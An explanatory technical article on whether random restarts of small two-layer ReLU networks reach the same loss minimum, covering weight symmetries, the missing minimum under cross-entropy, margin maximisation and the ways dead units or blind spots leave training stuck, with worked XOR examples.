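# Do random restarts of a small ReLU network reach the same minimum of the training loss?

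## What does it mean for two runs to reach the same optimum?

A two-layer ReLU network is a small neural network with one layer of hidden units between its inputs and its output. It uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn a list of numbers into a single number, which a program can use to choose between two classes. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network fits a fixed set of labelled examples. A random restart repeats the procedure on the same examples from new random weights. The second run nearly always ends at different weights, and sometimes at a different loss. "The same optimum" has at least four useful meanings, and even in a network with two hidden units, two runs can reach the same optimum under one meaning but not under another.

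### The network, the loss and one training step

For an input x, a network with h hidden units computes

f(x) = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to h.

Hidden unit j has input weights wⱼ (one per input), a bias bⱼ and an output weight vⱼ, and the output has a bias v₀. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is active on x if wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive. "Two-layer" refers to the two layers of weights, one into the hidden units and one out of them. The width h is the number of hidden units, and θ is the list of all weights and biases, which has nine entries for a network with two inputs and two hidden units.

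To classify, one converts f(x) into a probability p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) that the label is 1. The binary cross-entropy loss over n data points with labels yᵢ equal to 0 or 1 is

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ)) ].

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each point, so the loss is the average of the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A network that outputs a probability of ½ for every point has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The loss on a point is close to zero when the probability of the correct label is near 1, and large when it is near 0.

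Gradient descent repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss in each weight and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For this network the slopes are

∂L/∂vⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ) max(0, wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ)

∂L/∂wⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ) vⱼ xᵢ, summing only over the points on which unit j is active.

(The slope with respect to bⱼ is the second formula without the final xᵢ.) If a unit is inactive on every data point, all its slopes are zero, so its parameters don't change. Such a unit is usually called a dead unit.

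Across restarts, the data and the architecture are fixed and the starting weights are random. If each training step uses all n points, nothing else is random in principle. Often, though, each step uses a small random subset of the points, called a mini-batch, and then the order of the mini-batches is random too. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) write training as a map from the starting weights and a list of such random factors to the final weights. Their list also includes small irregularities in how the hardware computes. If all the factors on the list are fixed, the starting weights alone determine the final weights.

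### Stationary points and basins of attraction

Gradient descent stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A local minimum is a stationary point from which no small change of the weights lowers the loss. It is global if no lower loss exists and spurious otherwise. (With cross-entropy, there may be no finite weights that attain the lowest value.) A saddle is a stationary point from which some small changes raise the loss and others lower it. The loss above has no local maxima, because it is strictly convex in v₀, so from any point a shift of v₀ in at least one direction raises it.

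ReLU complicates the definition of a stationary point because the slope of max(0, z) jumps at z = 0, so the gradient doesn't exist there. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) extend the definition for squared loss by counting a point as stationary if no direction away from it has a negative slope. Training can reach these kinks even though random weights never hit them. When Wu and colleagues trained 50 ReLU units on five data points from very small starting weights, one group of units drifted to a kink and stayed there. Stationary points are also hard to tell apart using the loss curve alone. In the same run, the loss went flat three times. The first two plateaus were saddles, which the run left after about 42,000 and 152,000 passes through the data. The third was a local minimum, and the run was still there when training stopped at 500,000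 passes.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which a given training method ends at a given minimum, so it depends on the optimiser and its step size. *Visualizing Basins of Attraction for Different Minimization Algorithms* (Asenjo, Stevenson and colleagues, 2013) shows the effect of the optimiser in a physical system of three particles whose energy has four minima. The paper compares several minimisation methods with plain steepest descent in small steps, using the same 170,607 starting arrangements. FIRE, which builds up momentum as it moves downhill, ended at a different minimum from steepest descent for 3.7% of the starts at its smallest step size. BFGS, which estimates curvature and can take long steps, did so for 23%.

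Changing the optimizer may affect the overall odds of each outcome less than it affects where individual runs end up. For packed particles, *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings* (2026) reports that FIRE and steepest descent could reach different basins from identical starts, yet found basins of each size about equally often. Neural networks may behave differently, but for them too, where one particular start ends up is a separate question from how often each outcome occurs over many restarts.

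### Two ways to change the weights and nothing else

The standard toy dataset for small networks is exclusive-or, or XOR. It has four points, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, and no straight line separates the two classes. Here is a two-unit network, chosen by hand, that classifies all four correctly. Call it A:

- unit 1 has input weights (1, 1), bias 0 and output weight 4;
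- unit 2 has input weights (1, 1), bias −1 and output weight −8;
- the output bias is −2.

On the point (1,1) the units output 2 and 1, so f = 4·2 − 8·1 − 2 = −2. The four points in order give −2, 2, 2 and −2, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻²), about 0.127. (This isn't a minimum, since larger output weights would lower the loss further, but it will do as a place where two runs might stop.)

Swapping units 1 and 2 rearranges the nine weights into a different point in weight space, but f stays the same because the sum that defines it has the same terms in another order. A network with h distinct units has h! such orderings, which is 2 for this network and 3,628,800 for one with ten units. Under gradient descent, reordering the units of the starting weights reorders the units of the final weights in the same way and changes nothing else. If a program draws every unit's starting weights from the same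 distribution, all h! copies of a solution are therefore equally likely, and two restarts that find the same ten-unit solution will almost never have its units in the same order.

The second symmetry exists because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c. If we multiply the input weights and bias of unit 2 by 4 and divide its output weight by 4, the unit has input weights (4, 4), bias −4 and output weight −2. Its contribution on the input (1,1) is still −8, now computed as −2·4 instead of −8·1. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the rule for networks of any depth, and the bias always scales with the input weights.

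Because the scaling factor c can vary continuously, each unit that contributes to the output places a solution on a curve of equally good ones. With h such units, the curves span an h-dimensional surface, so a minimum of a ReLU network without weight decay is usually not an isolated point. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains more generally that continuous symmetries turn a minimum into a connected set, while discrete ones, such as reordering units, only make copies of it. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, removes the freedom to vary c because the penalty on each curve is smallest where the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equally large.

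Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged but, unlike reordering, it alters the course of training. After the change with c = 4, the slopes of the loss with respect to unit 2's input weights and bias are a quarter of what they were, and the slope with respect to its output weight is four times as large. The next gradient step therefore leads to a different function than it would have without rescaling, so two starts that compute the same f can end in different places.

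### Four senses of "same"

Two finished runs can agree in any of these senses:

1. The same loss value: the two final losses agree to within a stated tolerance.
2. The same weights up to symmetry: reordering and rescaling the units of one network gives the weights of the other.
3. The same function: both networks give the same f(x) for every possible input, including inputs outside the training data.
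4. The same connected low-loss region: a continuous path of weights leads from one network to the other, and the loss along it never exceeds a stated level.

Two networks with the same weights up to symmetry compute the same function, and two networks that compute the same function have the same loss. The reverse implications don't hold, and lying in the same connected region doesn't fit into this order. The networks below show this. They all have output bias −2 and give −2, 2, 2, −2 on the four XOR points, so they have the same loss of 0.127. Each unit is written as input weights, bias, output weight.

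| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | f at (½, ½) | f at (¾, ¾) | Weights of A up to symmetry? | Function of A? | Path to A with loss at most 0.127? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), 0, 4 | (1, 1), −1, −8 | 2 | 0 | | | |
| A rescaled | (1, 1), 0, 4 | (4, 4), −4, −2 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| A reordered | (1, 1), −1, −8 | (1, 1), 0, 4 | 2 | 0 | yes | yes | no |
| B | (1, 1), 0, 4 | (1, 1), −1.5, −16 | 2 | 4 | no | no | yes |
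| C | (1, −1), 0, 4 | (−1, 1), 0, 4 | −2 | −2 | no | no | no |

Network A turns into network B if we gradually change the bias of unit 2 from −1 to −1.5 and enlarge its output weight to compensate. The outputs at the four training points, and therefore the loss, stay constant throughout, but the function changes between those points. At (¾, ¾), A gives label 1 a probability of 50%, while B gives it 98%. Such changes are possible because the dataset is finite, and they are why a low-loss region can contain many different functions.

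A reordered gets a "no" even though it is the same network with its units listed in the opposite order. The output weight of the first unit is 4 in one version and −8 in the other, so any continuous path between them passes through a network where that weight is zero and only one unit works. One ReLU unit can only divide the plane along a straight line, so it gets at least one XOR point wrong. That point alone adds at least log 2 to the total loss over the four points, so every path reaches an average loss of at least 0.173, which exceeds 0.127. The straight path is much worse, with a loss of 2.04 at its midpoint. The same argument separates A from C.

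A third hidden unit removes the obstacle. Suppose its output weight is zero. Its input weights can then move freely until they match those of unit 1, after which output weight can shift gradually from unit 1 to unit 3 without changing f. Unit 1 can then take over the role of unit 2, and unit 2 the old role of unit 1, all at constant loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar theorem for networks with tanh units, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU: one unit per layer beyond the minimum width joins all the reordered copies into a single connected set. Whether two solutions are connected can therefore depend on the network's width, even when the functions they compute don't.

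Two networks can also compute the same function without being related by reordering and rescaling. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a three-unit example for two inputs x₁ and x₂:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6

max(0, −x₁ − x₂ + 2) + max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 10

The second line flips the sign inside every unit. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, each flip changes the sum by a linear term. Here the three linear terms add up to the constant −4, which the output bias absorbs. Ramakrishnan proves that all further symmetries come from this identity, apart from obvious redundancies such as a unit with output weight zero or two units that could be merged. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2020 theorem by Petzka and colleagues rules out any extra symmetry unless two units switch on along the same line.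 That can't be quite right as stated, because the three units in Ramakrishnan's example switch along three different lines. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) describes the same theorem as identifying redundancies beyond reordering and rescaling, which fits the example.

Ramakrishnan also shows that the weights with no extra symmetry are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given weights. The flip needs an exact cancellation that randomly drawn weights will not produce, but trained weights are not randomly drawn. In the 50-unit run of Wu and colleagues, most of the units that were not dead gathered in a few directions. Units that point the same way can share their output weight in any proportion without changing f, so if we compared weights only up to reordering and rescaling, we would count two such networks as different even though they compute the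 same function.

Trained networks can also fit the same data while computing different functions. Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, minimised cross-entropy plus a weight penalty on the four XOR points, using tanh units. With three or more hidden units and a weak enough penalty, every minimum they found fitted all four points, apart from a trivial one with all weights at zero. They then tested the networks on inputs between those points. Some output 0 all along the diagonal where the two inputs are equal, as network C does, while others output 1 in a band across the middle, along the opposite diagonal, as A does.

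Papers differ in what they count as the same optimum, so their counts of minima are hard to compare. Mehta and colleagues treat solutions with identical loss as one, which merges reordered copies but would also merge A with C. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack trained a two-unit sigmoid network from a grid of starting weights and sorted the final networks into 37 classes by the signs of their weights. They acknowledged that this rule, which generally puts a network and its reordered copy into different classes, was an approximation for drawing pictures. In *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error*, Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig (2019) adopt the view that minima far apart in weight space belong to one basin if a flat region joins them. Kwok and colleagues use "loss basin" more narrowly, for a low-loss region whose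 members can be joined by a straight line without a rise in loss (a loss barrier). Both usages differ from the basin of attraction defined above, which is a set of starting points.

Even if reaching the same optimum means only reaching equal loss, the comparison needs a tolerance. In a one-unit XOR network, Mehta and colleagues found a minimum and a neighbouring saddle whose losses differed by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Most training runs stop long before their losses converge closely enough to reveal a difference that small.

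## Does the cross-entropy loss have a minimum to reach?

Two runs can reach the same minimum only if the loss has one. Cross-entropy loss often doesn't, because if a network can classify every training point correctly, its loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but can't reach zero with finite weights.

To see why, define the margin mᵢ of a training point as f(xᵢ) if its label is 1 and −f(xᵢ) if its label is 0. The margin is positive exactly when the network classifies the point correctly, and the loss becomes

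L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)).

Now multiply the output weights and the output bias by c. This multiplies every margin by c and leaves the boundary between the classes where it was. For a point that starts with margin 1:

| c | Probability of the correct label | Loss on the point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.999955 | 0.000045 |

The loss keeps falling, but it stays positive for every finite c. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, make the same argument for networks of any depth without biases, scaling all the weights at once. (A program may still print a loss of exactly zero. In double precision, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1 once m exceeds about 37.)

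Scaling also limits where a run can get stuck. At a finite stationary point, a small change in c has no first-order effect on the loss, so Σ mᵢ/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) = 0. This sum is zero only if all margins are zero or negative margins offset the positive ones. The network therefore either outputs 0 on every training point or misclassifies at least one, and in both cases the average loss is at least (log 2)/n. On the XOR points this bound is higher than the loss of network A from the previous section, so every finite stationary point has a higher loss than A.

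### Optima as directions

Weights that grow forever have no final position, but they can have a final direction, θ/‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied this direction in networks where multiplying all weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. A two-layer ReLU network has this property, with power 2, if it has no output bias. (Hidden biases do no harm here, since they act as weights on an extra input fixed at 1.)

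Their main result for ReLU concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Once the average loss is below (log 2)/n, the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without bound. Any direction they approach is that of a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to mᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Finding the smallest weights that give every point a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to finding the weights of length 1 that make the smallest margin as large as possible, so the problem is called margin maximisation. A stationary point of this problem, or KKT point, is one where θ is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the margins that equal exactly 1. The best solution satisfies this condition, but other points can too. Margins matter because, when the weights are large, the points nearest the boundary have much larger terms e^(−mᵢ) than the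 rest and supply almost the whole gradient.

The loss approaches zero slowly. In a two-layer network it falls roughly as 1/(t log t) with training time t, and the outputs grow only as log t, so squaring the training time doubles them. Two runs of equal length can therefore end at different small losses even though both losses are approaching zero. The loss has no floor above zero in practice either. Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell and brought the loss of a convolutional network on handwritten digits below 10^(−800).

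Their theorem left open whether the direction could keep moving among several stationary points. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for gradient flow by proving that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. The direction can still change a good deal after the network classifies every training example correctly, as it did in their example with 10,000 hidden units and squared ReLU activations. For training with finite steps, Lyu and Li had to assume a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. Schechtman and Schreuder cover ReLU networks trained with a constant step size, with or without mini-batches, but they assume that the smallest margin relative to the size of the weights stays above some positive level. They prove that the direction approaches the set of stationary points, which is weaker than convergence to one of them.

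Two restarts can then count as reaching the same optimum if their weights converge to the same direction, up to a reordering of units. Rescaling a unit no longer produces another equivalent optimum, because the margin problem fixes each unit's scale, as weight decay does.

### Zero loss with different boundaries

Different starts can lead to different directions, some of them poor. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) proved that the stationary point need not even be a local optimum of the margin problem. Their example is a network with two hidden units and no biases, trained on two data points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1.

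Suppose unit 1 starts active on both points, with a positive output weight, and unit 2 starts inactive on both. Unit 2 is dead, so its weights never change and only unit 1 can fit the points. Unit 1's input weight vector turns towards (0, 1), halfway between the points, and its weights grow without limit, so unit 2's weights become negligible by comparison.

In another start, each unit is active on a different point and both output weights are positive. Each unit then turns towards its own point and never becomes active on the other, because the two points lie in nearly opposite directions.

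| Start | Limiting function, up to scale | ‖θ‖² needed for margin 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit active on both points, the other dead | max(0, x₂) | 8 |
| One unit active on each point | max(0, x₁ + x₂/4) + max(0, −x₁ + x₂/4) | 3.88 |

Both runs drive the loss to zero, but their limiting functions differ over most of the lower half of the plane. The first is positive only where x₂ is positive, while the second is positive everywhere except in a narrow wedge that points straight down. At (1, −1), for example, the second network's predicted probability of label 1 keeps rising, while the first network's output stays at a constant that depends only on the dead unit's starting weights.

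The first solution isn't a local optimum because we could tilt unit 1 slightly towards one point, use unit 2 to add a little to the other's margin, and get the same margins with smaller weights. Gradient flow doesn't find this improvement because unit 2 is dead. We can make the shortfall arbitrarily large by choosing two points whose directions are close enough to opposite.

Vardi and colleagues note that the bad start has a constant probability under standard random initialisation. For this example, I calculate a probability of about 0.6%, counting either unit as the dead one and assuming that the input weights point in uniformly random directions and the output weights are positive half the time.

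The limit can fail to be a local optimum even without dead units, as in a four-unit case that Vardi and colleagues construct, where every unit keeps nonzero weights. They prove that the direction is a local optimum, though perhaps not a global one, under the stronger condition that no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero from any training point in the limit. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin for a general norm. An optimiser such as Adam may favour a different norm and can therefore end with a different boundary.

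### When every start leads to one structure

For some datasets, gradient flow ends at the same function from almost any small start. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) prove this in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* for orthogonally separable data, meaning that any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. The starting weights must be very small, and each unit's input weights must have the same norm as its output weight. At the start, at least one unit with a positive output weight must be active on a point with label 1, and at least one with a negative output weight must be active on a point with label 0. No unit may start pointing exactly at the mean of the wrong class.

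Training then has two phases. While the weights are still tiny, each unit either turns towards the mean of the class that matches the sign of its output weight or dies. After that, the surviving units of each class grow and line up with a single direction, u₊ for label 1 and u₋ for label 0. This is the unit vector whose smallest inner product with the points of that class, γ₊ or γ₋, is as large as possible. The limiting function, up to scale, is

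f(x) = max(0, u₊·x)/γ₊ − max(0, u₋·x)/γ₋.

The hidden-layer outputs of all points in a class now lie along one line, a form of neural collapse. Restarts can differ in how many units remain active and how much each contributes, but the resulting networks compute the same function.

The condition on the data is severe because it only allows problems that need no hidden layer. Under this condition, adding up the inputs with label 1 and subtracting those with label 0 gives a vector that defines a straight line through the origin separating the classes. XOR doesn't meet the condition, and neither does the example of Vardi and colleagues, whose two points have the same label but a negative inner product. For more than two classes, Min and colleagues require a stricter separation and also require every unit to lean towards one class at the start.

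### Data the network cannot fit

Suppose the same input appears twice, once with each label. If the network assigns probability p to label 1 for that input, the two copies add −log p − log(1 − p) to the total loss. This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.386. The average loss over n points therefore cannot fall below 1.386/n.

A positive floor doesn't guarantee a minimum. Take the four XOR points and add a second copy of (1,1) with label 1, which makes the floor 0.277. The two-unit network

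f(x) = −M + 2M max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 3M max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

outputs −M at (0,0), M at (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 at (1,1). As M grows, the loss approaches 0.277 without reaching it, because the three consistent points still push the weights outwards. If the dataset held only the contradictory pair, any network with output 0 there would attain the floor.

Having too few hidden units has a similar effect. With one ReLU unit on the original XOR points, the network does best by separating one point from the other three and giving those three the same output. Two of the three share a label, so the best output gives that label a probability of ⅔. The loss then approaches 0.477, again only as the weights grow without bound.

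### Weight decay brings the minimum back

The cross-entropy loss has a minimum if the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², with λ > 0, is added to it. The total is log 2 when all weights are zero, and the penalty alone exceeds log 2 when ‖θ‖² is above (2 log 2)/λ. Only weights in the closed ball ‖θ‖² ≤ (2 log 2)/λ can therefore minimize the total. Since the total is continuous, it attains a minimum on this ball, whether or not the network can fit the data.

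Even when a minimum exists, some runs may not reach it. In the two-point example with λ = 0.01, gradient flow ends at a penalised loss of 0.168 from the start with a dead unit and 0.096 from the start with one unit per point. Without weight decay, the loss tends to zero in both runs, so the difference in their margins affects the final loss only when the penalty is added. A λ above about 0.26 removes the difference again, because the best network in this example then has all its weights at zero.

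As λ shrinks, the minimum moves farther from the origin. Lyu and Li cite a proof that the direction of the global minimum then tends to the one with the largest margin. Gradient flow without a penalty is not guaranteed to tend to that direction, as the dead unit shows. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) proves a similar result for losses that do attain their minimum, with functions defined on a continuous region. As weight decay vanishes, the minimisers approach, at least along subsequences, an optimal network with the smallest possible weights.

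### What changes with squared loss

Squared loss has a target value for each output, so overshooting the target increases the loss. The network max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs exactly 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the XOR points and has zero squared loss at finite weights. Doubling its output weights raises the average squared loss to 0.5. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is an alternative to cross-entropy for classification that can also reach zero, which it does once every margin m is at least 1. Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, show that minima with zero hinge loss lie in perfectly flat regions or on their edges.

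The existence of a minimum is harder to prove when a network cannot fit the targets exactly. *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* (Dereich and Kassing, 2023) proves that a minimum exists for two-layer ReLU networks of any width when the data fill a region with a continuous density. The theorem requires the loss at each point to attain its own minimum, as squared loss does, so it doesn't apply to cross-entropy with labels of 0 or 1.

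Even with squared loss, a finite dataset may have no minimum to reach. Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, give an example with six points, two hidden units and two outputs. They construct a sequence of networks in which some weights grow in proportion to k, the network's position in the sequence, while the total squared error is 5/k². The error tends to zero, but no finite weights achieve zero error. They could not determine whether this happens with ReLU for more than exceptional targets, and Dereich and Kassing still listed the question as open in 2023. Adding depth can make this problem worse. Kassing (2026), in *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property*, constructs a continuous target for which a small ReLU network with two hidden layers has no best squared-error fit.

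The two losses also differ in their curvature around a good solution. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, consider evenly spaced points on a line with arbitrary labels. They construct networks that give every point the margin γ and show that the largest curvature of the cross-entropy loss there is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which vanishes as γ grows. With squared loss and noisy labels, the loss is sharply curved at every network that fits the data exactly. Under cross-entropy, one should therefore expect a tiny gradient and a flat neighbourhood even while the weights are still growing towards infinity.

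## How does a small ReLU network get stuck?

A dead unit, which is active on none of the training points, adds nothing to the fit, and a unit active on all of them adds only a linear function. Either can leave the network with a loss well above the lowest possible value, as can some arrangements where units are active on only some of the points. Here, "stuck" means that the loss converges to too high a value, even if the weights keep growing, as they may under cross-entropy.

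### Four loss levels on XOR

The cases below use a network with two hidden units, trained on the four XOR points with cross-entropy loss. In each case, each unit is active on at most one point, and the network outputs the same value, v₀, on every point where neither unit is active.

| Unit 1 active on | Unit 2 active on | Points with output v₀ | Loss tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | all four | 0.693 |
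| (1,0) | nothing | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 0.477 |
| (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,1), (1,1) | 0.347 |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0), (1,1) | 0 |

When **both units are dead**, the output is v₀ on all four points. Two labels are 1 and two are 0, so the loss is lowest at v₀ = 0, where it equals log 2 (about 0.693) and every slope is zero. If the units' inputs are strictly negative on all four points, a small change in the weights leaves both units dead, so this is a local minimum.

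Suppose unit 2 is dead and unit 1 is active only on (1,0), with a positive output weight. Training drives the loss on (1,0) towards zero. The network gives the other three points the same probability of label 1, which settles at ⅓. The average loss tends to 0.477, the best that a single unit can do on XOR. Unit 2 has no gradient, so the network can escape only through changes to unit 1.

Write z(x) = w·x + b for the input to unit 1. Training on (1,0) raises z at the other points too, so the unit may become active on (0,0) or (1,1). But both have label 0, and as soon as the unit is active on one of them, that point pushes z back down. The push is proportional to the error on the point, which is about ⅓ once v₀ has settled. The push from (1,0) is proportional to 1 − p(1,0), which shrinks towards zero, so it loses once p(1,0) exceeds ⅔. The only point that could help is (0,1), which has label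 1. However, z is linear, so

z(0,1) = z(0,0) + z(1,1) − z(1,0).

The first two terms on the right stay at or below zero and z(1,0) is positive, so z(0,1) is negative, and it falls further as the unit grows. Under gradient flow, then, unit 1 never becomes active on (0,1). (A large enough finite step could still throw it across.)

The network can get stuck at a loss of 0.347 even when both units are alive. This happens when unit 1 has a positive output weight and fits (1,0), while unit 2 has a negative output weight and fits (0,0). The two remaining points have opposite labels but get the same output, so each gets a probability of ½. In one such start, unit 1 has input weights (1, −1.5), bias −0.25 and output weight 4, and unit 2 has input weights (−1, −1), bias 0.5 and output weight −4. A similar calculation shows that neither unit then becomes active on the remaining point it could help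 fit. If unit 2 had started out active on (0,1) with a positive output weight, the loss would have gone to zero.

*Loss Surface Modality of Feed-Forward Neural Network Architectures* (Bosman, Engelbrecht and Helbig, 2019) also reports four loss levels, three of them local minima, on XOR with two hidden units and cross-entropy. The networks used ELU units, which resemble ReLU but keep a nonzero slope for negative inputs, so dead units can't be the only reason a small network gets stuck.

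### Dead units in larger networks

The all-dead minimum exists for any finite dataset, because sufficiently negative biases switch off every unit on every point. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks of any depth under squared loss. They also show that this minimum is not global if the first layer has at least three units and the average target at some input differs from the overall average. The proof uses three units to build a narrow tent-shaped function around that input, which corrects the output there without changing it at any other data point.

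We can still leave a dead-unit state without ever raising the loss, by reducing the dead unit's output weight to zero, moving its input weights wherever they are needed, and then increasing the output weight again. In the 0.477 case, we could move unit 2 until it is active on (0,1) alone, and the loss would then fall to zero. So the dead-unit states on XOR are spurious local minima but not spurious valleys. Gradient descent doesn't follow this path because the loss is constant along the first part of it.

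One can also reset dead units directly. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this in a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input using only a few active units at a time. The autoencoder has 131,072 hidden units and is trained on the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Resetting the dead units to point towards inputs the network reconstructed badly gave a lower final loss than ordinary training.

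### Points on which no unit is active

Świrszcz and colleagues call such points a blind spot of the network. Their smallest ReLU example has one hidden unit, squared loss and five data points on a line:

| Input x | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The function max(0, x − 3) fits the first three points exactly and outputs 0 on the last two, so the total squared error is 9 + 9 = 18. To see that this is a local minimum, change all the weights slightly and let γ be the change in the output bias. The unit is still inactive at x = 1 and x = −1, so the output at both is γ, and their combined error is

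(γ + 3)² + (γ − 3)² = 18 + 2γ².

The other three points already had zero error, so their errors can't decrease to compensate, and the total is at least 18. But max(0, −7x − 4) has a total error of 14. It fits the point at x = −1 but not the ones at 4 and 5. The two points in the inactive region pull the output bias in opposite directions, as (0,1) and (1,1) do in the 0.347 case on XOR.

Laurent and von Brecht study two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained with the hinge loss on two classes that a straight line or plane can separate. They prove that blind spots are the only way these networks get stuck. At every stationary point, if a data point still has a positive loss, no unit with a nonzero output weight is active on it. They also prove that with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of replacing them with zero, every stationary point is either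 a global minimum or has all its output weights at zero. If the two classes also carry equal total weight in the loss, every local minimum is global.

A short calculation gives a similar result for cross-entropy. Suppose u·x + c is positive on every point with label 1 and negative on every point with label 0. At a stationary point the slopes in wⱼ and bⱼ are zero, and therefore so is this combination of them:

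(vⱼ/n) Σᵢ (p(xᵢ) − yᵢ)(u·xᵢ + c), summing over the points on which unit j is active.

Every term in the sum is negative, because the two factors always have opposite signs. The expression can be zero only if vⱼ = 0 or unit j is active on no point. Away from the kinks, a ReLU network on separable data can therefore stop changing at finite weights only if every unit is dead or has output weight zero. It can also get stuck while its weights are still changing, if some points stay in a blind spot as the weights that fit the others grow.

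With leaky ReLU, every data point contributes to the sum, so all the output weights must be zero. These weights are not a minimum, because we can lower the loss by turning a unit's input weights towards u and giving it a small positive output weight. A leaky ReLU network trained with cross-entropy on separable data therefore has no local minimum at finite weights.

These guarantees are narrow. Laurent and von Brecht show that their result fails with three or more classes, where a unit can be active on a point and still not reduce its loss. Leaky ReLU also loses its advantage on harder data, where networks that use it are likely to have local minima that misclassify training points, according to *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification* (2018).

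### Units divided badly between regions

A network can also get stuck when it has enough units, all in use, but too many in one part of the data and too few in another. Świrszcz and colleagues construct an example with three ReLU units, squared loss and six data points with one-dimensional inputs. The three points on the left, at −1, 0 and 1, have targets 3, 0 and −1. The three on the right, at 10, 11 and 12, have targets −3, −4 and −6. When the targets are plotted against the inputs, neither group lies on a straight line, but the left group bends more sharply.

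| Units on the left | Units on the right | Error on the left | Error on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both arrangements are local minima because a pair of units fits its three points exactly and a single unit gives the best straight-line fit to its points. To get from the worse arrangement to the better one, a unit would have to leave the right-hand group, which would raise the error there before the error on the left could fall. Unlike in the dead-unit cases, no unit here can move without raising the loss.

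Extra units don't always remove a bad minimum. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) considers a teacher network with two inputs and three ReLU units, whose input weights point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. The loss is the expected squared error over Gaussian inputs, as if the dataset were infinite. A student network with positive output weights has a spurious local minimum at every width of three or more units. This minimum is an isolated point with three units but becomes flat with more, because one student unit can be split into several that point in the same direction and share its output weight.

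### Networks that are linear on all the data

If every unit is active on every training point, the network computes a linear function (plus a constant) on the data, however many units it has. A small enough change to the weights keeps every unit active, so the function stays linear on the data. If the network already computes the best linear fit, no such change can reduce the training loss.

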